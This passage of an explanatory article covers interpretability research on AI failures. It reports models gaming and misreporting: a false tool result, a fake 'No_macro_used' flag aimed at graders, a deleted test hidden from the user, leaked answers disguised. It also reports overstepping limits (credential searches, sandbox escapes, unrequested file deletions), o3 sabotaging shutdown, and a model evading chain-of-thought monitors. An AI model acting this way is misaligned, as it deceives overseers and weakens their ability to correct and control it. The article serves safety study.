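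The real graph had the same structure. Features for "ends in 91" were active across the original problem, so Opus 4.6 had worked out the answer before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, it attended to both its earlier answer and the tool's output, but the earlier answer influenced the report more.

### What the graph leaves out

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, but removing a feature is a large one. Suppose a later feature has strength ReLU(a − 1), where a is the strength of an earlier feature. If a is 3, the later feature has strength 2 and the gradient is 1, so the estimated contribution is 3 × 1 = 3. Removing the earlier feature would lower the later one only from 2 to 0, so the estimate is 50% too high.

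The graph also contains only the features the crosscoder learned, and it shows the rest of the computation as an unexplained remainder.

A basic attribution graph also takes the attention weights as given. In the table, 491 scores higher because the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, which the table doesn't explain. This is a serious gap for debugging, because an engineer would most like to know why the model gave the tool so little weight. Anthropic's publications establish that the earlier answer had the stronger influence, but they don't explain why.

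Researchers can test the links by changing features and running the model. In the invented example, removing "ends in 91" would leave 492 ahead by 2.0 and raise its probability to about 88%. If the real model still answered 491, it would have another route to that number. They would also check that later features weakened as the graph predicts, and that removing unrelated features of similar strength had little effect.

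Anthropic does not describe a test of this kind for the 491 case. It relies on agreement between the graph and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences. The NLA's descriptions had already suggested that the model was returning to an answer it had calculated earlier, and the researchers used the graph to check this.

### A cached answer or a plan to deceive

The researchers first suspected deception because features related to bugs and deception were active in the transcript. But in the NLA's descriptions, references to deception appeared at the false answer and not at the tokens before it, which made planned deception less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than preparing to deceive.

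The signs of deception were clearer after the answer. SAE features for false information and deliberate errors became active. At the token after "491", the tool's description of the activations mentioned an attempt to give "a subtly wrong answer". When the researchers had Opus 4.6 write the user's next message in the transcript, it produced questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

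This last check needs no access to activations, but it would be stronger with a comparison to cases where a tool really had returned 491. If the model wrote equally doubtful messages in those cases, the messages would not be evidence about the false report.

Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6's false report came from attention to its earlier answer, and that the model afterwards represented its own behaviour as misleading or even deceptive. The evidence explains where the number came from better than it explains why the model did not disclose the discrepancy. A model that intended to hide the tool's error would also have to work out 491 first, so the attribution graph is compatible with both Anthropic's explanation and deliberate concealment. The absence of earlier deception readings is evidence against a plan to deceive, but an SAE may lack the relevant feature and an NLA describes only one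 layer. Opus 4.6 also did not correct its report once the discrepancy was present in its activations.

Two changes to the prompt could help distinguish the explanations. If the cause is a cached answer, false reports should become rare on problems too hard to solve while reading the question, such as multiplying two ten-digit numbers. If the cause is concealment, the model should misreport less often when its instructions state that the user can see the tool's output.

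A company could also catch many of these errors without a diagnosis, by using software to compare the number the model reported with the number the tool returned. The diagnosis matters more for training. A developer who thinks the model reported a cached answer could train it on problems where the tool's result is surprising and reward it for reporting the conflict. Evidence of planned deception would call for a much wider search for deception, because the same tendency could appear in tasks that don't involve tools. Anthropic had no evidence that the behaviour had spread to other kinds of deception, but considered this a theoretical concern.

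### Mythos Preview and the forbidden macro

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. One case in the card comes from a training transcript, so no customer encountered it. The model had to complete a task without macros, small programs that automate steps in an application, but it used one anyway. At the top of its script it set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true, although the script never used that variable.

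Anyone who reads the script can see that the flag is false. The internal readings added a possible motive. The NLA's text on the flag described a marker meant for "potential checkers" and suggested that it might be there "to cheat detection". It also contained guesses about how a grader, the program or model that scores answers during training, would examine the file. The model's visible text never mentioned a grader.

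The corroboration is weaker here than in the 491 case. Anthropic did not test whether any representation of a grader affected what the model wrote. The NLA might have inferred a grader from the flag's name, as a person would. It referred to a grader at several neighbouring tokens, but the activations at all of them may encode that name, so the doubt remains. The steering experiment in which Opus 4.6 gave more odd numbers used a different model and an artificial prompt, so it shows only that such representations can affect a model's output.

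In a second transcript, the model had to repair some software without modifying its test files. The repair broke another test. The model deleted that test and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The NLA's text referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, although the instructions in this case had mentioned a reward. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but the researchers found no SAE feature for graders.

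Anthropic trusts the NLA on this point and suspects that its SAE was too small to have learned the feature. If so, the missing feature is not evidence against the NLA's reading. Researchers could help settle the matter by training a linear probe on transcripts where the model openly discusses a grader, then applying it to these two. The probe might not be decisive either. When Anthropic built one for the related question of whether the model represented its situation as a test, the results were noisy and matched the NLA's only weakly.

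The order of events was more informative in an incident from internal use. An early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain records, which contained the answer to its task. While looking into an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating and privileged information became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked number with a wider margin of error so that it would look less suspicious.

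The activations helped to distinguish the accident from what followed, but the motive for the wider margin was already in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version of Mythos Preview.

### A feature can restrain what it describes

Another experiment on Mythos Preview shows why it can be a mistake to blame a false report on a deception feature that is active at the time. In a coding session, an early version lacked the credentials it needed and searched for them in places where it should not have looked. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search.

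The model searched less when the researchers subtracted this feature's direction, and worked on the task by ordinary means. Adding the direction also reduced searching, because the model more often stopped and declined to continue. In some other situations, adding a moderate amount made the bad action more common, but adding a larger amount made it rarer. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the action and something like disapproval of it.

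Permanently removing such a feature might therefore remove part of what leads the model to refuse. To find out, an engineer would have to steer the feature in both directions, at several strengths, and measure refusals separately from the bad action.

Anthropic also looked for causes of destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked the model to delete. The researchers cut off real transcripts from the company's own coding sessions just before the destructive step and let an early version of Mythos Preview continue from there. Steering with directions for calm and relaxation made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. Steering with directions for frustration or caution made them rarer.

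This is stronger evidence than a list of active features, and it concerns failures that occurred in use. But the researchers did not propose making the released model more frustrated.

### Screening training transcripts by their features

All these investigations began with a transcript that someone had singled out. Training produces far too many transcripts for people to read, so Anthropic also used SAE features to choose which ones to examine. It monitored a fraction of training transcripts this way for Opus 4.6 and did so on a larger scale for Mythos Preview.

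The researchers first listed the concepts they were worried about, including reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress. Software generated pairs of texts with and without each concept and used them to find the matching SAE features. The researchers also added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

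At intervals during training, the researchers sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if this value reached the 99th percentile of a separate calibration set. Claude models sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a story in which a character lies. People then read the most worrying transcripts.

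Anthropic describes three of the many episodes that this process found:

- The model searched the computer's files for the criteria used to grade it, while a feature for strategic manipulation was active.
- The model got around the limits of a task in a web browser by running commands outside the tools it had been given, while features for snooping and for bypassing security were active.
- The model emptied some files that it had no tool to delete, while a feature for guilt and shame was active.

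The last episode exposed a bug in the training setup, which lacked a deletion tool that the researchers had meant to provide. The model's solution worked, and training would normally reward it. Anthropic worried that rewarding an action the model represented as wrong might encourage it to ignore instructions elsewhere.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the screening. The threshold alone implies a good many, since each feature will flag about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, whatever they contain. With 20 features that vary independently, the share of harmless transcripts with at least one flag would be:

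1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

In a sample of 100,000 transcripts, that would be about 18,000 flagged transcripts. The real number would probably be lower, because features for related concepts tend to be active together, but it would still be too many for people to read. The result depends heavily on how well the Claude models sort the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic has not published an error rate for that step.

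Long transcripts may produce more false alarms, as long prompts did with Gemini's MultiMax probe, because the screening also relies on the highest value. Anthropic could reduce the problem by calibrating on transcripts of similar length, though it doesn't mention this in its description of the method.

The screening must also miss some bad transcripts, and their number is harder to estimate. If the SAE has no feature for a certain kind of misbehaviour, the screening won't flag transcripts that contain it. To estimate how many it misses, people would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts and count the bad ones.

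### From a flagged transcript to a change in training

Anthropic reports that it sometimes corrected training problems that the screening had revealed, but it does not specify which ones or how much the corrections changed the final model. It never used feature activations directly as a training signal. Penalising a model whenever a deception feature is active could teach it to deceive without activating that feature, and the screening would then stop working.

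Internal tools were less helpful for finding how training had made bad behaviour more common. The researchers cut off transcripts just before a bad action, then had the finished model and an earlier version continue them. The earlier version had not been through post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The finished model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the earlier version, but it deceived and took destructive actions slightly less often.

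The researchers then tried to explain these changes through SAE features and mostly failed. The effect of a given feature often changed during training, so a rise or fall in its activation did not predict what the model would do. For Mythos Preview, a plain text search worked better than this internal analysis. The researchers searched the training data for phrases and commands from the bad transcripts and found examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour. Nobody reported a simple baseline of this sort for the language-switching case.

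### Later models and the suspicion of being tested

Anthropic continued this kind of monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7, the next model it released after Mythos Preview. Interpretability has since remained one of several sources of evidence, and the models' behaviour has also changed the company's assessments. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents found in cybersecurity evaluations.

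Anthropic's *Announcements* dates the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to 9 November 2026. In tests that used a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running code), most tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both new models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it draws on interpretability research alongside training monitoring, transcript reviews and outside testing.

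In automated audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it was aware of being tested. In most of these turns, the signs appeared only in the activations, so counting the times the model mentions a test would miss them. In transcripts from Anthropic's own coding sessions, about 0.3% of turns showed such signs.

To find out whether this awareness affected the results, Anthropic ran audits of an early version of Mythos Preview while subtracting directions associated with being tested or monitored. The researchers built each direction from pairs of prompts that differed in that respect. As a control, they steered with directions from unrelated pairs, such as sentences about a train arriving or leaving.

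Subtracting the test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly by making the model cooperate more with people trying to misuse it. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The ordinary audits had therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but do not seem to have hidden serious deception. Repeating the experiment on Mythos 5.2 would help show how much of the improvement in the sandbox tests depends on the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

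## OpenAI models that gave harmful or over-validating answers

Anthropic mostly failed when it tried to use SAE features to explain how training had changed its models. OpenAI had more success with a simpler case. Its researchers briefly fine-tuned GPT-4o, which was then one of the models behind ChatGPT, on bad advice and compared its activations before and after.

Models trained on bad advice about one subject also gave harmful answers about others. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a copy of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, it began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from one subject to others emergent misalignment. Betley and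 colleagues had discovered it earlier in 2025, when GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code.

The misaligned copies of GPT-4o, a deployed model, were made only for research. The researchers deliberately trained them on bad advice, but never trained them to recommend robbery.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. They gave every copy the same 44 prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training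 on any set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version. They narrowed these down in four steps:

1. They averaged each feature's strength over the 44 prompts, before and after the bad training, and ranked the features by how much they had increased.
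2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at a fixed strength and graded the answers.
3. For the 40 features with the strongest effects, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment and read the texts that activated them.

The feature with the largest effect had ranked tenth in the first step. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text and, in chats, on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil villain. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment almost completely in the copy trained on insecure code, but less so in the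 copy trained on bad legal advice.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Someone who gives bad advice about cars might be careless or malicious, so strengthening such a character makes the bad answers easier to predict. That character also behaves badly in other situations, so the misalignment spreads. To test part of this account, the researchers steered the original model with the toxic persona feature and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on all the sets of incorrect advice and worsened on almost all the correct ones. This shows why training on bad advice would strengthen the feature, which the steering results alone could not show.

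### An early warning and a repair that didn't need it

The toxic persona feature might help developers notice bad training data early. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, the feature became noticeably more active with 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were incorrect.

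The researchers already knew which feature to watch, but they also ranked the features using only examples from the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and three sarcasm features were in the top 100. Someone who read the top 100 labels could therefore have found all four before knowing what the model would do wrong.

A warning based on the toxic persona feature would miss some problems. Fine-tuning on human-written answers, including harmless ones, sometimes made GPT-4o give incoherent and mildly misaligned answers, but the feature was barely active in those models.

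Repairing the misaligned models took very little data. The copy trained on insecure code returned to almost zero misalignment after about 120 examples of secure code. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced its misalignment to 0.5%, but did not fully undo the cause. The copy repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona feature did not return to its original level.

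Neither repair used the SAE. A developer who knew that a model had been trained badly could have tried training it on more good examples straight away, so the SAE contributed an explanation and a possible warning.

The same paper also reports a failure that the researchers had not planted. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained to answer every request, for use in internal evaluations, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked harmless questions about problems in their lives. About 7% of its answers to the 44 prompts were misaligned, and roughly half of those recommended suicide. Wang and colleagues think the training to answer everything probably caused this, but they did not trace it to a feature or investigate it as fully as the failure they had planted.

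### Why the most changed features may not be the cause

Fine-tuning changes many things at once. Suppose training on bad health advice raises the activation of a feature for medical topics from 1 to 4 and that of a feature for deception from 0.1 to 0.5. The medical feature would rank first by size of change, even if removing it would not make the model more honest. Comparing the model with a copy trained on correct health advice would remove most of the difference in the medical feature, because both copies would have learned to discuss medicine.

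Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made this stricter comparison on four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Of the 200 features that increased most, the majority still had no obvious connection to misalignment, and many concerned the structure of a conversation or particular tokens. The researchers read the features' labels, chose about 30 candidates per model and steered the model with each one. About 20% of the candidates caused misalignment, and a feature's rank did not predict how effectively it did so.

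The features' labels were more useful than their ranks. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 features each, drawn at random from the same lists of 200. At the best strength that kept answers coherent, the random features produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for the chosen ones.

A feature can also contribute to worse advice without becoming more or less active. For example, its activity might be 2 both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning might change later layers so that the same activity leads to worse advice. A ranking by change in activity would not put this feature near the top, because its change is zero.

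A large change in a feature's activity is sometimes a good clue. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features that became less active in the misaligned copies of GPT-4o. The feature whose activity fell most is normally active at the start of the assistant's answer and on text that explains things in a neutral, practical tone. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned copies, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent.

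Many of the features that repaired the model in this way did little to misalign the original model when the researchers subtracted them. OpenAI therefore describes these features as protective, and the persona features as active drivers of misalignment. An engineer who tested only whether a feature could cause misalignment would have missed some of the best ways to suppress it.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) also uses the change in activity to list candidate features, and separates those that merely accompany misalignment from those that help cause it. All these comparisons need a closely related model that behaves well, which an engineer with a failing model may not have.

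### Estimating what a feature contributed

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes OpenAI's next method, which needs only the misbehaving model. The method starts from a prompt that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and estimates how much each feature made the bad answer more likely.

Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over a large collection of prompts, and d the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Mean ablation replaces a · d with ā · d and leaves the rest of the activation alone. If L is the model's loss on the bad answer, which is higher when the answer is less likely, the change is:

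ΔL = L(with ā · d) − L(with a · d)

A positive ΔL means that the bad answer becomes less likely without the feature's unusual activity, so the feature had contributed to it.

Ablating every feature in turn would be too slow, because the SAEs that Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use have two million. At 100 runs per second, testing them all at a single token would take more than five hours. They avoid this with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line near the current activation. The change in a straight line is its slope multiplied by the distance moved. The slope in the feature's direction is g · d, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The distance is (ā − a) · d. This gives:

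ΔL ≈ (g · d)((ā − a) · d)

Reversing the order of ā and a changes the sign, which gives the attribution score δ:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

One backward pass through the model gives g for every token of the prompt. Each feature then needs only a few multiplications.

A high δ does not yet show that a feature has anything to do with the bad behaviour. A feature for English prose, for example, would make any English answer more likely. The researchers therefore compute δ again for a good answer to the same prompt and subtract it. With invented numbers, three features might score as follows:

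| Feature | (a − ā) · d | g · d, bad answer | g · d, good answer | δ, bad answer | δ, good answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tone | 3 | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| English prose | 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Medical topic | 10 | −0.002 | −0.001 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The medical feature is by far the most active, but its score is close to zero because neither answer depends on it. If the straight-line estimate is right, setting the hostile feature to its average would multiply the bad answer's probability by about 0.55 and the good answer's by about 0.86. If the two answers had been equally likely before the change, the bad one would then be about 0.64 times as likely as the good one.

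An activation in the prompt cannot depend on later text, so the distance moved is the same for both answers and only the gradient differs. The score therefore finds features that were active before the model began to answer and that favoured the bad answer over the good one. It misses any feature that first becomes active during the answer, even if that feature made the rest of the answer worse.

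The researchers average the scores over all tokens in the prompt and many pairs of answers to reduce the influence of any one choice of words. They recommend using answers that the model itself produced. A gradient alone would identify features that could produce a given answer, but δ also requires those features to be active on the prompt.

For simplicity, the formula ignores the SAE's encoder and uses only the feature's direction. So a direction can score highly even where its feature is inactive, as with feature 3 in the toy SAE.

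### When the straight line is wrong

Like the estimates in Anthropic's attribution graph, δ is reliable only if the gradient stays roughly constant, in this case between a · d and ā · d. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that δ does badly on the flat parts of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends.

Suppose a feature affects the loss through a sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1. The feature's current value is 6 and its average is 0. Moving from 6 to 0 changes the sigmoid by about 0.5. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015. The method would rank this feature low despite its large effect, because the feature is already so active that a small change makes almost no difference.

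One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points along the way. In this example, the average slope at 5, 3 and 1 is about 0.083, and 6 × 0.083 is again about 0.5. This takes three gradient calculations instead of one. The researchers used the simpler formula and used steering to test the features it selected.

That last step matters even with a better formula. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared several attribution methods, including integrated gradients, with direct ablation and steering of SAE features in GPT-2 Small, an old model, as it classified the sentiment of sentences. They found that ranking features by importance and predicting the direction of their effects are separate abilities, so a method must be tested on both. They also warn against treating agreement between attribution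 methods as a substitute for an intervention.

### Misalignment and undesirable validation

In their first experiment, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. The words most closely associated with these features included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy".

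The second experiment concerned a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. To give an invented example, a user might believe that all their colleagues are plotting against them, and the model might reply that they are right to trust nobody. The researchers used 148 pairs of answers and again kept the top 100 features.

For comparison, they made a second list of 100 features in each experiment, choosing those whose activity differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate, well-behaved one. They then steered with every feature on both lists, subtracting its direction from the misbehaving model to see whether the problem became rarer and adding it to the well-behaved model to see whether the problem appeared. GPT-5 graded the answers.

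In both experiments, more of the features selected by attribution could change the behaviour, in either direction, and their average effect was larger. The researchers also marked the typical range of effects for random features. They expect attribution to have a bigger advantage after broader training, which would change many features unrelated to the failure.

The steering test doesn't depend on the attribution formula, so its result is good evidence that attribution produces a better shortlist than the change in activity. But it doesn't show that an engineer needs an SAE. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Soligo and colleagues, who built a contrastive vector, like those in the regex case, from misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models less so. This method needs neither an SAE nor gradients, and it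 could use the same 35 or 148 pairs. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods of this kind. A fair comparison would measure how many bad answers each method removes and how much other behaviour it changes.

### The "provocative" feature

The same feature ranked first by attribution in both experiments, and no other feature on either list caused either problem as strongly. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The 53% is presumably in percentage points, since that model had shown no misaligned behaviour beforehand.

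The words most closely aligned with the feature included "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "revolt". GPT-5 described the texts that activate it most as long political arguments and emotionally charged public commentary, and the answers produced by steering as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature, though the activating texts alone might have suggested "political commentary".

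Dupre la Tour and Mossing found the overlap surprising. Misalignment and excessive validation may share an internal cause. A more ordinary explanation is that the bad answers in both experiments tended to be more dramatic than the good ones. An answer that eagerly confirms a user's suspicions may well use stronger language than one that questions them, and attribution would then pick out the language along with the validation.

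An engineer could check this by sampling many answers and keeping only pairs in which the good and bad answers are equally calm. If the feature still ranked first, tone would be a less likely explanation. If another feature replaced it, that feature would be a better candidate for the cause of the validation itself. People should grade some of these answers without knowing which came from a steered model, because GPT-5 might mistake heated language for harmful content. In the earlier study, Wang and colleagues read a sample of high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned and confirmed that most of the answers were misaligned.

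Researchers also got the 53% and 40% by adding the feature, so these results don't show that it normally causes the failure. Vetter and colleagues found that, in their open-weight models, a feature's power to cause misalignment did not predict its power to suppress it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that were strongest at causing misalignment failed to repair the misaligned versions in all three subjects tested.

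A more relevant test for debugging is to subtract the provocative feature from the misbehaving model and count the remaining bad answers. Subtracting many of the features selected by attribution did reduce the problems, but the 53% and 40% come from the opposite test, adding the feature. The engineer would also ask the steered model for a political speech, a heated scene in a novel and a blunt review, since suppressing this feature might make all of them worse. A simple baseline would be to instruct the model to stay calm and question doubtful claims.

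### From a feature to the data behind it

To find what in training might have produced the misalignment features that cause misbehaviour, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power, which seem like an obvious source.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on the documents. The human-written texts did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The subject matter alone was therefore not enough, and the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing also played a part. The web documents were a substitute for the models' undisclosed training data, so the experiment cannot identify the original source. It does show that an engineer could remove documents that strongly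 activate a harmful feature without fixing the failure.

### No published case on a released model

Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't identify either misbehaving model as a product or connect the second one to the overly agreeable GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. They used steering to test features and did not report a fix that reached users. The attribution study appeared on OpenAI's alignment blog, whose posts OpenAI describes as informal updates. The persona study was reviewed more formally, and Wang and colleagues presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026.

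Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward because they knew about the misbehaviour beforehand, a language model could easily detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. Attribution removes the need for a second model, but an engineer still needs prompts that produce both good and bad answers, and a way to tell those answers apart.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a later case in which it used this method to debug a released model. For GPT-5.6, however, it added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect people using it for cyberattacks. These do a similar job to the probes Google developed for Gemini.

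OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gave a new reason to develop such methods. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Astra can control this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit a model that don't depend on its written reasoning.

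## Failures explained without looking inside the model

OpenAI withdrew the overly agreeable GPT-4o update within days and explained the failure using user feedback, test results and training records, not the model's activations. Developers have explained other failures by reading transcripts, rewording prompts, and checking training data and rewards. An interpretability tool has to improve on these methods to be worth the extra work.

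### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that it had even supported delusions.

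By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A developer can restore an earlier version without diagnosing the problem, but may then repeat the mistake in the next update.

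OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. The changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9:

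| Weight of user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

If two changes each shift 20% of the weight towards what users like, the candid answer still wins when engineers test either change alone but loses when they combine the two.

OpenAI did not report an experiment that tested its explanation. It could have retrained the model with different combinations of the changes and counted the sycophantic answers from each version. Training all eight combinations of the three changes would be expensive for a model of this size, but running the test on a smaller model might be enough to find out which changes mattered.

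The tests before release missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to expose the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that OpenAI now suspects caused it. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

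A linear probe for sycophancy would probably not have helped, because anyone who thought of building one could have written an ordinary test instead. Comparing activations from the old and new versions, as Xiao and Aranguri did for OLMo 2, might have revealed the change without anyone knowing what to look for. But asking another language model to list the differences between the two versions' answers might have revealed it too.

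### Following the goblins to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger habit, mentioning goblins and gremlins, for which OpenAI had stronger evidence of the cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

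The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were getting the goblins. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, the rate was therefore about 78 times as high as in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

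A possible flaw in this comparison is that playful answers may be more likely both to contain "goblin" and to have other qualities that the reward favours. A developer could check whether the reward favours the word itself by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again. A lower score would mean that it does. OpenAI does not report this test.

Goblins also appeared for users who had not chosen the Nerdy personality, even though the reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit had spread from answers given with the prompt to answers given without it. It also describes a feedback loop in which answers written by one model become training examples for later fine-tuning. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many mentions of goblins and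 gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This supports the view that the habit had become part of the model and did not depend on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions. OpenAI's account gives no results for a model trained from the start with the corrected rewards and data, which would be the best test of the diagnosis.

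### Changing the instructions about shutdown

Rewording a prompt can also test a diagnosis, and it takes much less work than retraining. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this approach in 2025 to investigate a failure that Palisade Research had found in deployed models. In Palisade's simulated environment, a model works through a series of mathematics problems and learns partway through that requesting the next problem will shut it down. Palisade reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

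Some people took this as a sign that models want to preserve themselves. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* tests a simpler explanation, that the model had two conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which mattered more. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions of the environment:

| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
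| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clear instruction that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| Same priority, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

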